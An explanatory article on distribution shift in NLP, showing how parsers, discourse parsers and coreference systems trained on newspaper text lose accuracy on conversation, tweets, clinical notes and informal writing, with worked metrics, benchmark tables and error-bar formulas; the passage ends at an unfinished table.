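# How language models trained on written text lose accuracy on speech, tweets and learner language

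## Parsers, their scores and what distribution shift means

A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, such as which word is the subject and which noun an adjective describes. Nearly all current parsers are statistical, meaning that they learn from sentences people have already analysed. For many years, the English sentences came mainly from newspapers. When people use these parsers on telephone conversations, tweets or language learners' essays, the error rate rises, sometimes to more than double. *Distribution shift* is the general name for a difference between the data a model learned from and the data people use or test it on.

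Distribution shift affects every kind of language-processing model, but it is convenient to study in parsers because they give an answer for each word that is either right or wrong. Researchers can count the errors and look at what the words the parser got wrong have in common. Dozat and Manning (2016) point out in *Deep Biaffine Attention for Neural Dependency Parsing* that frequent wrong parses can severely reduce the performance of programs that take parses as input.

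### One sentence, its tree and its scores

Each word in a sentence has a *part-of-speech tag*, which is its word class. In "I want the red one", "I" is a pronoun, "want" a verb, "the" a determiner and "red" an adjective. The tag for "one" depends on how it is used. Universal Dependencies (UD) is a shared set of guidelines for annotating grammar in many languages. Its English guideline on pronouns, *PRON*, tags "one" as a number by default, as in "one of the best reasons", as a pronoun when it means people in general, and as a noun wherever it could take a plural ending or an adjective. In "the red one" it has an adjective, so it is a noun.

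A *dependency tree* then links the words. Every word except the main word of the sentence depends on exactly one other word, its *head*, and each link is labelled with the grammatical relation. The main word attaches to an artificial root node.

| Word | Tag | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | pronoun | want | nsubj (subject) |
| want | verb | root | root |
| the | determiner | one | det (determiner) |
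| red | adjective | one | amod (adjectival modifier) |
| one | noun | want | obj (object) |

A set of links counts as a tree if it meets three conditions, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook: the root has no head, every other node has exactly one, and a single path leads from the root to each word. The links can therefore never run in a circle. *Universal Dependencies v2* (2020) lists UD's 37 relations, including some rarely needed for newspaper text, such as *vocative* for a name used to address someone and *reparandum* for words that a speaker abandons and replaces.

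A *treebank* is a collection of sentences with their trees. Annotators either draw the trees themselves or correct a parser's output, and some older treebanks were converted automatically from a different grammatical format. Developers train a parser on one part of a treebank and hold back another part to test it. The human-made trees in the held-back part are the answer key, called the *gold annotation*.

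Suppose a parser treats "red" as a noun. It attaches "the" to "red", which is wrong, and it attaches "red" to "one", which is right, but with the label *compound*, as if "red one" were built like "morning flight". The other three words come out correctly. Four of the five heads match the gold annotation, so the *unlabelled attachment score* (UAS) is 80%. Only three words have both the right head and the right label, so the *labelled attachment score* (LAS) is 60%. Put generally:

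UAS = words with the right head ÷ all words

LAS = words with the right head and the right label ÷ all words

Yu (2017), in *Semi-Supervised Methods for Out-of-Domain Dependency Parsing*, explains that one percentage is enough to score a parser because every word has exactly one head, so the parser gives one answer per word. Scores from different publications are harder to compare because Yu includes punctuation marks in the score, while Dozat and Manning leave them out for their main English test. A difference of about a point between two publications may come only from how they treat punctuation.

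### How a parser chooses a tree

A five-word sentence has 625 possible trees, not counting labels. A 24-word sentence, about the average length in the news data that Yu used, has a 32-digit number of possible trees. No parser can score that many trees one at a time, and developers have two main ways to avoid doing so.

A *graph-based* parser scores each possible link, and a tree's score is the sum of its links' scores. Each of the five words could depend on any of the other four or on the root, which makes 25 possible links. Older parsers computed each link's score from long lists of yes-or-no features, such as "the head is *plays* and the dependent is *football*", each with a weight learned from the treebank. If that pair of words never occurred in the treebank, the feature had no useful weight, and the parser had to rely on less specific features, such as the words' tags.

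Dozat and Manning replaced the features with a neural network. It runs over the sentence in both directions and produces a vector, a list of numbers, for each word in its context. From this vector the network derives two smaller ones, h for the word in the role of a head and d for the word in the role of a dependent. The score for word j as the head of word i is then

s(j → i) = hⱼᵀ U dᵢ + hⱼᵀ u

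where training sets the values of the matrix U and the vector u. The first term measures how well the two words fit together as head and dependent. The second term involves only the head and measures how likely that word is to have any dependents at all: high for a verb like "want", low for "the". Mathematicians call this form *biaffine*, hence the name of the parser.

If every word took its best-scoring head, "red" could depend on "one" and "one" on "red". At test time the parser therefore runs a maximum spanning tree algorithm, which finds the set of links with the highest total score that forms a tree. A separate classifier picks the label for each link. On the newspaper text of the Penn Treebank, the usual English test at the time, the parser reached 95.7% UAS and 94.1% LAS.

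A *transition-based* parser never looks at all the links together. It goes through the sentence from left to right and builds the tree one action at a time, with a *stack* for words it is still working on. In the version that Jurafsky and Martin present there are three actions. *Shift* moves the next word onto the stack. *Left-arc* makes the top word of the stack the head of the word below it and removes the lower word. *Right-arc* makes the lower word the head of the top word and removes the top one. The example sentence takes ten actions:

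| Action | Stack afterwards | Words left | New link |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | root | I want the red one | |
| shift, shift | root, I, want | the red one | |
| left-arc | root, want | the red one | want → I |
| shift, shift, shift | root, want, the, red, one | none | |
| left-arc | root, want, the, one | none | one → red |
| left-arc | root, want, one | none | one → the |
| right-arc | root, want | none | want → one |
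| right-arc | root | none | root → want |

A classifier picks each action from the current state of the stack and the remaining words. Developers train it by replaying the gold trees as sequences of actions and using every state in each sequence as an example. The method is fast because each word goes onto the stack once and leaves it once.

The simplest transition-based parser cannot undo a choice. Suppose the classifier chooses left-arc as soon as "the" and "red" are on top of the stack. "The" becomes a dependent of "red" and leaves the stack, so it can't be attached to "one" when that word arrives. This is one way to arrive at the faulty tree that scored 80% and 60% above. Many parsers reduce the problem with *beam search*, which keeps several partial trees and drops the lowest-scoring ones as it goes. Mate, the parser in most of Yu's experiments, keeps 40.

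Under distribution shift, both types of parser depend on what was in their training treebank. An unfamiliar word distorts the scores of all its possible links in a graph-based parser, or the choice of the next action in a transition-based parser. Neighbouring words may then get the wrong heads too.

### What a pretrained encoder adds

Treebanks are small and expensive, while unannotated text is cheap. Parsers that learned from yes-or-no features made little use of unannotated text. Such a parser treats "sofa" and "couch" as no more alike than "sofa" and "although", so what it learns about one doesn't help it with the other. *Word embeddings* changed this by representing each word as a vector, with similar vectors for words that occur in similar contexts. Developers can compute these vectors in advance from large amounts of raw text, so a word missing from the treebank can still have a usable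 vector, close to those of words the treebank contains. Yu notes that parsers did considerably better with these vectors than with vectors that started from random values.

Early embeddings gave a word the same vector in every sentence. A *pretrained encoder* is a neural network that processes the whole sentence and gives "one" different vectors in "the red one" and "one of the best reasons". Its developers train it on raw text, typically to predict missing or following words. The parser's scoring layer, biaffine or otherwise, takes these vectors as input and learns from the treebank. Most encoders also split rare words into pieces, so a misspelling or a newly coined word shares at least some pieces with known words.

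None of this adds grammatical annotation. The encoder may have processed a million emoji, but the parser on top of it learns where to attach them only if its training treebank contains an emoji or a token with a similar vector.

### Three ways in which the data can change

Write x for a sentence and y for its gold tree. A treebank is then a sample from a probability distribution p_train(x, y), which says how often each combination of sentence and tree turns up in that kind of text under those annotation rules. The test data come from p_test(x, y). There is distribution shift whenever the two differ:

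p_train(x, y) ≠ p_test(x, y)

A joint probability can be split as p(x) p(y | x) or as p(y) p(x | y), and distribution shifts are usually classified by which factor changes. The thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) sets out the definitions.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the correct analysis of any given input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, someone posts "I want the red one" with a heart emoji at the end. The annotation guidelines cover emoji, and the five words keep the heads they would have without the heart. But a parser trained only on newspapers that don't contain the symbol may make it the object of "want".

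In *label shift* the frequency of the answers changes: p(y) differs, p(x | y) stays the same. People in conversation address one another by name much more than newspaper articles address anyone, so the relation *vocative* becomes more common, even if each single vocative looks just as it would in a newspaper. That alone is enough to cause errors. Take some invented figures. In the training text, 2% of the names at the start of a sentence are vocatives and the rest are subjects; a comma follows 90% of the vocatives and 10% of the subjects. Given a name with a comma after it, the probability of a vocative is

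(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16%

and "subject" is the better guess. Now let 40% of the names in the conversation be vocatives, with the commas distributed as before. The same sum gives 86%. A parser that has learned the newspaper odds will go on choosing "subject", and will mostly be wrong.

In *concept shift*, p(x) stays the same but p(y | x) differs, so the right answer for the same string changes. With parsers this usually means that the annotation rules differ. The Penn Treebank tags "everyone" as a noun, with the same tag as "table", whereas Universal Dependencies (UD) counts it as a pronoun. A tagger trained on the Penn Treebank scheme, with its noun tag converted to the UD noun tag, gets "everyone" wrong every time on a UD treebank, even though the text isn't unusual. Michel gives an extreme example, a yes-or-no task in which the test distribution swaps the probabilities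 of "yes" and "no" for the same inputs, so the better a model does on one version, the worse it does on the other.

Writers define these terms differently. Hupkes and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, sort studies by whether p(x), p(y | x) or both differ. They call a change in p(y | x) "label shift", which is called concept shift here, and a change in both "full shift". They also treat the pretraining text as a separate distribution. This makes sense for a parser with a pretrained encoder, since a spelling that is missing from the treebank can be common in the pretraining text.

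Real shifts usually involve several changes at once. Moving from newspapers to recorded conversation brings new words, a different mix of relations and, often, a treebank made by another team with different annotation conventions. A drop in LAS combines the effects of all three, but they need different remedies. Raw text from the new genre can help a parser handle unfamiliar inputs, but it can't teach the parser that the new treebank labels "everyone" as a pronoun when the old one didn't.

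### From the Wall Street Journal to broadcast talk

For about two decades, English parsers were trained almost entirely on text from a single newspaper. The *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank has about 40,000 sentences and a million words. *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation* (McClosky, Charniak and Johnson, 2006) describes a field that mostly trained and tested its parsers on this source, and the worry that they had become too finely tuned to it.

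An early measurement came from Gildea (2001), in *Corpus Variation and Parser Performance*. The second source was the Brown corpus, a collection of American prose from many genres, whose annotated part is largely fiction. The parsers of the time built nested phrases rather than dependency trees, so the score is an F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall over labelled phrases, and one should not set it beside LAS figures. McClosky and colleagues give the results:

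| Training text | Test text | F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | Wall Street Journal | 86.4 |
| Wall Street Journal | Brown | 80.6 |
| Brown | Brown | 84.0 |
| both | Brown | 84.3 |

The newspaper-trained parser lost 5.8 points on Brown. Mismatched training text accounts for 3.4 of those points, since a parser trained on Brown itself reached 84.0. The other 2.4 remain either because fiction is harder to parse or because the Brown treebank is only about half the size of the newspaper one. Adding all the newspaper sentences to the Brown training sentences gained only 0.3 points (last row).

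Better parsers still scored lower outside the *Journal*. The parser that McClosky and colleagues started from scored 89.7 on the *Journal* and 82.9 on Brown, a loss of 6.8 points. It scored 74.0 on Switchboard, a corpus of telephone conversations, with no special treatment for hesitations or repairs.

Yu ran the same kind of comparison for dependency parsers and more genres. The training data were about 39,000 *Wall Street Journal* sentences prepared for the CoNLL 2009 parsing competition. The first row below gives the LAS on the competition's news test, and the other rows give the LAS on texts from OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus of several genres. MST is a graph-based parser and Malt a transition-based one. Mate builds trees by transitions and rescores them with a graph-based model.

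| Test text | Malt | MST | Mate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL news test | 84.7 | 86.9 | 90.1 |
| Newswire | 81.7 | 84.8 | 87.1 |
| Pivot texts (Bible passages) | 83.0 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
| Broadcast news | 78.1 | 79.4 | 81.2 |
| Magazines | 74.7 | 77.1 | 79.3 |
| Broadcast conversation | 70.5 | 73.4 | 74.4 |

Mate's score falls from 90.1% on its news test to 74.4% on broadcast conversation, or from about one wrong word in ten to one in four. Its score on broadcast news, which presenters mostly read from a script, is about halfway between the two. Mate loses three points even on newswire, so "news" is not a single distribution, though the table cannot show how much of the loss comes from the text and how much from differences in annotation.

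All three parsers keep their rank on every row, so neither design avoids the loss in accuracy. But Mate's lead over MST shrinks from 3.2 points on the news test to 1.0 on broadcast conversation, a loss of about two thirds. Anyone who judged progress by the news test alone would have overestimated how much the newer parser improved accuracy on conversation.

These figures predate pretrained encoders. Joshi, Peters and Hopkins (2018), in *Extending a Parser to Distant Domains*, tested a phrase-structure parser with vectors from ELMo, one of the first widely used encoders. It scored 94.3 on the *Journal* and averaged 90.3 across the genres of Brown, a loss of 4 points. A leading earlier parser had dropped from 92.1 to between 83 and 86. They also ran a parser without the ELMo vectors, which scored 3.4 points lower than the ELMo version on Brown even with gold part-of-speech tags, and they attributed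 most of the improvement to the encoder. Brown, however, is published prose in complete sentences, so it is much closer to newspaper text than conversation is.

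## How out-of-domain tests are built

The losses on Brown, Switchboard and broadcast conversation were all measured by running a parser trained on newspaper text on another corpus and comparing its scores on the two. This is easy to do, but two corpora usually differ in more than genre. Three other designs hold more of these differences constant.

| Design | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
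| Test on another corpus | the test text, and often the annotation rules | the trained model |
| Leave one genre out of training | the training data | the test sentences and their gold annotation |
| Challenge set of unusual genres | the test text, chosen to differ from the training text | the trained model and, ideally, the annotation rules |
| Paired versions of a sentence | one detail, such as a spelling or a grammatical error | the trained model, the topic and most of the words |

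Corpora that match in everything except genre are rare. *How Much Does Corpus Choice Change Dependency-Distance Estimates?* (2026) compares two UD treebanks for each of 38 languages. Only the Arabic, Armenian and Italian pairs match in language variety, period, speakers, genre and whether the text is a translation. Size can also be a problem. *The UD-NewsCrawl Treebank* (2025) reports record scores for its parser on two older Tagalog treebanks but warns that both are too small for a proper comparison.

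One way to build an out-of-domain test is to leave a genre out of training. Researchers train one model on every genre in a corpus and another on all but one, then test both on the genre the second model didn't see. Another way is to build a challenge set, a new corpus of text chosen because it is unlike the training data. GENTLE, a collection of unusual English genres, is an example.

Some tests run the model on two versions of each sentence, such as a learner's sentence before and after correction, or a sentence from an inference test before and after rewording. Because the two versions are otherwise almost identical, any difference in score must come from the change. The comparison does not measure the effect of other differences between domains, such as genre. Even after its grammar is corrected, a learner's essay may be harder to parse accurately than a news report for a parser trained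 on newspapers.

### Parsing the web in 2012

Petrov and McDonald's *Overview of the 2012 Shared Task on Parsing the Web* describes a competition that tested parsers on text unlike their annotated training data. Eleven teams submitted 20 parsers. The teams could use about 30,000 annotated sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and large amounts of unannotated web text for training. The organisers then tested each parser on Yahoo! Answers, newsgroup posts and reviews of local businesses. The baseline below is a transition-based parser trained only on the newspaper sentences, and the winner is the dependency-track entry with the highest average score on the web texts.

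| Test text | Words not in the newspaper training data | Baseline LAS | Winner's LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 11.5% | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| Newsgroups | 23.1% | 81.6 | 85.4 |
| Reviews | 29.5% | 78.1 | 83.9 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 27.7% | 76.6 | 81.2 |

The baseline averaged 78.8 on the web texts, 10.6 points below its newspaper score. The winner lost 6.2 points, although six other entries beat it on newspaper text. Unfamiliar words explain some of the loss, but not why scores were lower on Yahoo! Answers than on reviews, which had more unfamiliar words. Petrov and McDonald point to the many questions and imperatives in Yahoo! Answers, both uncommon in newspapers.

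Some of the lost points came from faulty gold labels. The organisers produced the dependency trees automatically from phrase-structure annotation, using a converter whose developers had worked mainly on newspaper text. When a web writer listed things without an "and", the converter often labelled them as appositions, as if each item renamed the one before. A parser could therefore lose points for analysing such a list correctly.

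The rules also forbade training on annotated web text, so the competition could not measure how well a parser trained on Yahoo! Answers would parse text from that site. Without that score, we can't tell how much of the 10.6-point gap comes from the change of domain and how much comes from text that is hard to parse even for a parser trained on it.

### Separating shift from difficulty

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate the two with three scores. SS is the score of a model trained and tested on the source genre, such as news. ST is the score of the same model on the target genre, such as tweets. TT is the score of a model trained and tested on the target genre. From these they define two drops:

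source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

The source drop is the raw difference that most publications report. The target drop compares two models on one test set, so the difficulty of the text affects both scores. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

source drop = target drop + (SS − TT)

where SS − TT is the difference in difficulty between the two genres for models trained on each.

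In their example, a model scores 90 on its own genre and 75 on a new one, a source drop of 15. If a model trained on the new genre scores 80 there, the wrong training data accounts for only 5 of those points (the target drop), and the harder text accounts for the other 10. If the model trained on the new genre scores only 70, the outside model beats it by 5, so the mismatch in training data has not lowered its score. In Gildea's comparison, TT is the Brown-trained parser's score on Brown, and target drop made up more than half of the newspaper-trained parser's loss.

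Calderon and colleagues computed the source drop and the target drop for more than 14,000 combinations of model, training genre and test genre, across seven tasks that did not include parsing. For inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, differences in difficulty accounted for 83% of the variance in the source drop of fine-tuned models and 6% of the variance in the target drop. For sentiment analysis, the figures were 34% and 8%. They conclude that challenge-set studies tend to overstate how badly models handle a shift, because the sets contain hard text and the studies report only the source drop.

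The target drop is hard to measure because it requires enough annotated text in the target genre to train a model, and researchers usually call a genre out-of-domain because it lacks that text. They usually work around this by training on a mixed corpus with one genre left out.

### Finnish: a challenge set and ten left-out genres

Kanerva and Ginter (2022) used both designs in *Out-of-Domain Evaluation of Finnish Dependency Parsing*, each with a biaffine parser on top of a pretrained encoder. Their challenge set, Finnish-OOD, has 2,122 sentences from five sources. To test on it, they trained the parser on Finnish-TDT, a general treebank. The maintainer of Finnish-TDT annotated the whole challenge set under the same guidelines, which keeps annotation differences small. The parser had to find the word and sentence boundaries itself.

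| Test text | Words | Sentence splitting (F-measure) | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish-TDT test set | 21,099 | 87.2 | 91.0 |
| Web documents | 6,906 | 80.3 | 86.4 |
| Online discussions | 3,071 | 86.2 | 83.9 |
| Poems and song lyrics | 2,005 | 55.5 | 76.1 |
| Tweets | 2,070 | 57.8 | 69.5 |
| Clinical notes | 5,330 | 53.1 | 66.1 |

Kanerva and Ginter report a loss of nearly 26 points for clinical notes and about 20 for tweets, but the scores in the table give losses of 24.9 and 21.5. Both pairs of figures are source drops. The clinical notes are nurses' records from an intensive care unit, full of abbreviations, misspellings and sentences without a main verb. They might be hard even for a parser trained on thousands of them, but nobody trained one to test this.

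Kanerva and Ginter measured the target drop for the ten genres inside Finnish-TDT by removing each genre from the training data in turn and comparing the result with the parser trained on everything. Scores for eight genres hardly changed, with five losing between 0.6 and 1.2 points and three gaining half a point or less. Sentences from grammar books lost 3.5 points, from 89.2 to 85.7, and legal text lost 7.5, from 93.4 to 85.9.

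Legal text looks about as hard as the grammar-book sentences when the training data contains none of it, but has the second-best score of all ten genres when it is included. The source drop understates this shift. It is only 5.1 points, because it compares the score of 85.9 without legal training data to the parser's overall score of 91.0, and legal text is easier than average once the parser has trained on it.

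Some of the 7.5 points may come from sentence splitting rather than the choice of heads. The sentence splitter was also trained without legal data, and its score on legal text fell from 72.6 to 45.2. A misplaced sentence boundary can separate words from their heads, and the parser then cannot attach them correctly.

### Discourse parsing with one genre missing

The Georgetown University Multilayer corpus (GUM) suits this design because it has many written and spoken genres, all annotated under one set of guidelines. *Why Can't Discourse Parsing Generalize?* (Liu and Zeldes, 2023) used a version with 12 genres to test discourse parsers. A discourse parser cuts a text into units of roughly a clause, groups them into a tree that covers the whole text, and labels how the parts relate, such as cause, purpose or concession. The span score is an F-measure for the grouping, and the relation score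 also counts the labels. In these experiments the parser received the correct units.

They began by testing across corpora, with a *Wall Street Journal* discourse treebank of about the same size as GUM. The span scores were:

| Training text | Tested on the *Journal* | Tested on GUM |
|---|---|---|
| *Journal* | 76.5 | 65.3 |
| GUM | 72.7 | 69.9 |

The *Journal*-trained parser lost 11.2 points when tested on GUM, while the GUM-trained parser gained 2.8 points when tested on the *Journal*. Liu and Zeldes take this as evidence that parsers trained on many genres generalise better. *Can we obtain significant success in RST discourse parsing* (2024) reports the same asymmetry for parsers built on the language model Llama 2 and draws a similar conclusion.

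But the table's columns, which compare parsers on the same test set, show less asymmetry than its rows. On GUM, the *Journal*-trained parser scores 4.6 points below the GUM-trained one. On the *Journal*, the GUM-trained parser scores 3.8 points below the *Journal*-trained one. These target drops are nearly equal, so most of the asymmetry in the rows arises because the *Journal* is easier. On another score, which checks whether the parser identifies the more central part of each pair, the target drop is 7.5 points for the *Journal*-trained parser and 8.5 for the GUM-trained one.

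Comparing training sets of equal size gives stronger evidence that variety helps, though the benefit is small. Liu and Zeldes built two sets of three genres each and a third with about half as much text from each of the six genres. Each set contained about 5,700 units. On six other genres, training on the three-genre sets gave average relation scores of 38.0 and 38.4, and training on the six-genre set gave 40.0.

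They then left out one genre at a time. In the next table, both scores in each pair are for the same four test documents, and each score is an average over three training runs.

| Genre | Span, genre in training | Span, genre left out | Relation, genre in training | Relation, genre left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How-to guides | 76.5 | 67.1 | 54.6 | 44.8 |
| Biographies | 70.4 | 68.8 | 51.2 | 43.2 |
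| Academic writing | 77.0 | 75.2 | 59.8 | 55.7 |
| Travel guides | 78.3 | 77.4 | 51.8 | 49.3 |
| Fiction | 66.3 | 64.5 | 43.7 | 42.1 |
| Interviews | 73.3 | 73.0 | 50.9 | 49.7 |
| Reddit | 66.0 | 66.6 | 44.2 | 43.3 |
| News | 71.7 | 72.2 | 49.1 | 51.3 |

How-to guides show the same pattern as Finnish legal text, with the second-highest relation score when the parser has trained on them and a drop of almost 10 points when it hasn't. Fiction and Reddit have the lowest relation scores of the eight genres even when the parser has trained on them, but they lose less than 2 points when it hasn't, so they are hard to parse without being especially unlike the rest of the training data. The parser scored slightly higher on news when news was left out of its training data, which suggests that annotating more news would be a poor use of time.

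Liu and Zeldes examined the parser's errors on how-to guides. In news, "once" and "until" nearly always indicate time, but in an instruction such as "Don't use a joke until you're completely comfortable with it", the clause states a condition, which the parser missed. Headings also caused errors, because how-to guides phrase them as commands and other genres rarely do.

Conversation was by far the hardest genre. The parser trained with conversation data had a relation score of 26.7 on it, compared with 21.8 for the parser trained without. GUM contained very few conversations at the time, so a larger set might help more than this 4.9-point gap suggests.

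### OntoGUM: vlogs easier than news

Coreference resolution means finding all the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing, such as "Rachel", "she" and "her". Most English systems train on OntoNotes, whose rules differ from GUM's. For example, GUM allows "a farm outside town" to refer back to something already mentioned, but in OntoNotes a phrase with "a" can only begin a new chain of references. *OntoGUM* (Zhu, Pradhan and Zeldes, 2021) converts GUM's coreference annotation to the OntoNotes rules so that such differences don't count as errors. *Anatomy of OntoGUM* (2021), by the same researchers, gives the conversion steps. Annotators checked 371 converted expressions by hand and found eight conversion errors.

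A leading neural system scored 79.6 on OntoNotes and 64.6 on OntoGUM, a loss of 15 points. The genres did not follow the order one would expect:

| Test text | Score |
|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 79.6 |
| Video blogs (vlogs) | 73.3 |
| Interviews | 68.2 |
| Conversation | 68.0 |
| Reddit | 61.7 |
| News | 60.6 |
| How-to guides | 57.4 |
| Textbooks | 55.5 |

A system can score higher on an unfamiliar genre than on a familiar one. Zhu and colleagues consider vlogs, which are unscripted speech, quite unlike the OntoNotes texts, although OntoNotes does contain some broadcast conversation. Yet the system scored almost 13 points higher on vlogs than on news, which makes up about 30% of OntoNotes.

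Two features make vlogs easy for this task. Pronouns account for 66% of the expressions to be linked, against 19% in news, and they are generally easier to link than nouns. The system also received speaker labels, which help with "I" and "you" but would often be missing in a real application. These features can't be the whole explanation, because Reddit posts have speaker labels and 55% pronouns but scored only a point above news. The exact vlog score also deserves little weight, since the corpus had only five vlog transcripts.

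The 15 points are again a source drop. GUM was too small to train a comparable system, so there is no TT score. Zhu and colleagues also ran an older system of hand-written rules, which needs no coreference training data, and its score fell from 57.8 on OntoNotes to 39.7 on OntoGUM. OntoGUM may be harder for any system, but some of the fall may also be due to shift, because the rules rely on part-of-speech tags and names from other programs trained largely on news.

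Coreference systems with better encoders still score lower on out-of-domain text. In *A Controlled Reevaluation of Coreference Resolution Models*, Porada, Zou and Cheung (2024) gave four systems the same newer encoder. All four scored between 80 and 82 on OntoNotes and about 66 or 67 on OntoGUM, where the oldest design did best.

### Other causes of a drop

Leaving out a genre makes the training set smaller, which alone can lower the score. Legal text made up 12% of the training words in Finnish-TDT, so the 7.5-point loss when it was left out could partly be an effect of size. Size is unlikely to explain much of the loss, because fiction made up 16% and removing it lowered the score by only 1 point. Training sets from different corpora can differ much more in size. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a parser for medieval Latin inventories was trained on 14,516 tokens of such inventories.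 It beat every parser trained on existing Latin treebanks by at least 29 points of LAS, including one trained on 450,554 tokens of Thomas Aquinas. Size cannot explain that result, since the larger training set did worse, but differences in annotation may have contributed.

Some experimenters supply the correct word and sentence boundaries, and others make the program find them. When a tokenizer cuts a word in the wrong place, the parser cannot avoid an error, and on the Finnish tweets this limited LAS to 92.1 at best. *Worth Their Weights?* (Gessler and Zeldes, 2026) measured the effect of boundaries in discourse parsing, with parsers trained and tested on the same corpus. On a newer version of GUM with 16 genres, one parser scored 51.3 when it received the correct units and 46.5 when it had to find them. On the *Journal*, the same design scored 55.5 and 52.5. Making the parser find the units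 therefore widened the gap between the corpora from 4.2 to 6.0 points, though the gap also reflects GUM's finer set of labels.

Pretraining makes the term "out-of-domain" less exact. The Finnish parser's encoder was pretrained on 3.3 billion tokens of raw text, 52% of it from discussion forums and 33% from the web. Online discussions and web documents were absent from the treebank but not from the encoder's training data, and the parser scores best on these two parts of Finnish-OOD. Hospitals keep nursing notes private, so the encoder's data can hardly have included many. Forum posts and web pages also resemble the treebank more closely, and Kanerva and Ginter's experiment cannot separate the effect of this resemblance from that of pretraining.

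### Margins of error

Every test set is a sample, and another 2,000 words of tweets would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a score p on n independent items, each either right or wrong:

SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For a parser with 80% LAS on 2,000 words, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.0089, or 0.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the margin is about 1.8 points.

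Parsing errors are not independent, however. One wrong head often leads to another in the same sentence, and a nurse who uses an unusual abbreviation will probably use it throughout the record. Miller corrects for such clusters by adding a term:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1 ÷ n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is 1 if word i is right and 0 otherwise, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different words in the same cluster, such as a document. If errors tend to occur together, most of the products are positive and the margin widens. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the simple one. The same factor would raise the parser's 1.8 points to more than 5. The clinical part of Finnish-OOD has 5,330 words but comes from only two patients' records, too few to estimate how much scores vary between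 records.

Comparing two models on the same test set reduces the uncertainty, because both tend to fail on the same difficult words. With r for the correlation between their scores word by word, the standard error of the difference is

SE(A − B) = √(SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

If two parsers score near 80% on 2,000 words, the margin on their difference is about 2.5 points when r is 0 and 1.1 points when r is 0.8. A higher r narrows the margin only when both parsers are scored on the same test set, as when one was trained with a genre and the other without it. For the Finnish legal text, the margin on the 7.5-point loss is about 1.6 points even with r at 0. If we tripled that margin to allow for clustering, the loss would still be well above zero, although the test text comes from only three legal documents. The half-point gain for student magazines could easily be chance, since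 it was measured on 928 words from two documents.

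## Tweets and informal writing: unknown words, symbols and loose syntax

A post might read "omg want the red one so bad no cap" ("no cap" means "no lie"), followed by a heart-eyes emoji. A tokenizer has to split the message into units that the model has vectors for, and it can lose information in the process. Units that are preserved may still be missing from the annotated data used to train the model for its task. The message also has no subject or punctuation. Each of these problems can lower accuracy, and fixing one may not fix another.

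### What the tokenizer keeps and what it loses

Older parsers used a fixed list of whole words, each with its own features or vector, and gave all other words a single "unknown" entry. "Omg", "homie" and a heart could therefore all share that entry, and had to be analysed from the neighbouring words and clues such as capital letters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains that a whole-word vocabulary must either grow without end or leave countless words unknown.

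Most current tokenizers use pieces of words instead. *Byte-pair encoding* (BPE) builds its list of pieces from a sample of text. It starts with single characters, merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new piece, counts again and repeats. Take a tiny sample that contains "going" six times, "in" five times, "gone" four times and "doing" three times:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New piece |
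|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + n | 14 | in |
| 2 | g + o | 10 | go |
| 3 | in + g | 9 | ing |
| 4 | go + ing | 6 | going |

After four merges, "going" is a single piece, but "gonna", which isn't in the sample, is split into "go", "n", "n" and "a". Real tokenizers have tens of thousands of pieces and may well include "gonna". *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out that a BPE vocabulary reflects the text it came from, so whether it includes "gonna" depends on that text.

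WordPiece, a related method, still replaces a whole word with a special unknown token if the word contains any character outside the tokenizer's vocabulary. A dog emoji and a bicycle emoji that are both missing from the vocabulary therefore have the same vector.

Byte-level BPE avoids unknown tokens. Computers store each character as one or more bytes, and a byte has only 256 possible values. The tokenizer in *Pearl-Chat* (2026), which describes a language model for Luganda, starts from those 256 values, so it can represent any input. The drawback is that it can split rare symbols into pieces. Most emoji take up four bytes, and an emoji too rare in the tokenizer's training text for its bytes to be merged into one token becomes up to four tokens, none of which means anything alone.

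Fragmentation may matter less than one would expect. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested language models on text split in unusual ways, such as "cat" into "c" and "at", and found them robust to it. This may not hold for rare emoji, because "cat" appears often in training data in its usual form, while a rare emoji seldom appears in any form.

### Slang, emoji and filler in an inference test

Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, measured what informal wording does to inference models. In SNLI, a standard inference test, each item has two sentences. The premise is an image caption, and a crowdworker wrote the hypothesis. The model decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open, in which case the answer is "neutral". Aluguvelly altered 9,842 of these pairs by rule in three ways, and then in all three ways together:

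- The slang version has "gonna" for "going to", "homie" for "friend" and similar substitutions in both sentences.
- The emoji version replaces common nouns and verbs with emoji, on average 3.2 words per pair.
- The filler version adds one of nine phrases, such as "no cap", "deadass" or "tbh", to the end of the hypothesis.

Aluguvelly trained two encoders on unaltered pairs. ELECTRA-small has 14 million parameters and a WordPiece tokenizer, and RoBERTa-large has 355 million parameters and a byte-level BPE tokenizer. Aluguvelly also gave the test pairs to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI chat model from 2024, with instructions but no examples. MultiNLI is a second inference test, with ten genres that include fiction, government documents and telephone conversations. The figures are percentages of correct answers, with margins of half a point or less.

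| Model and test | Clean | Slang | Emoji | Filler | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
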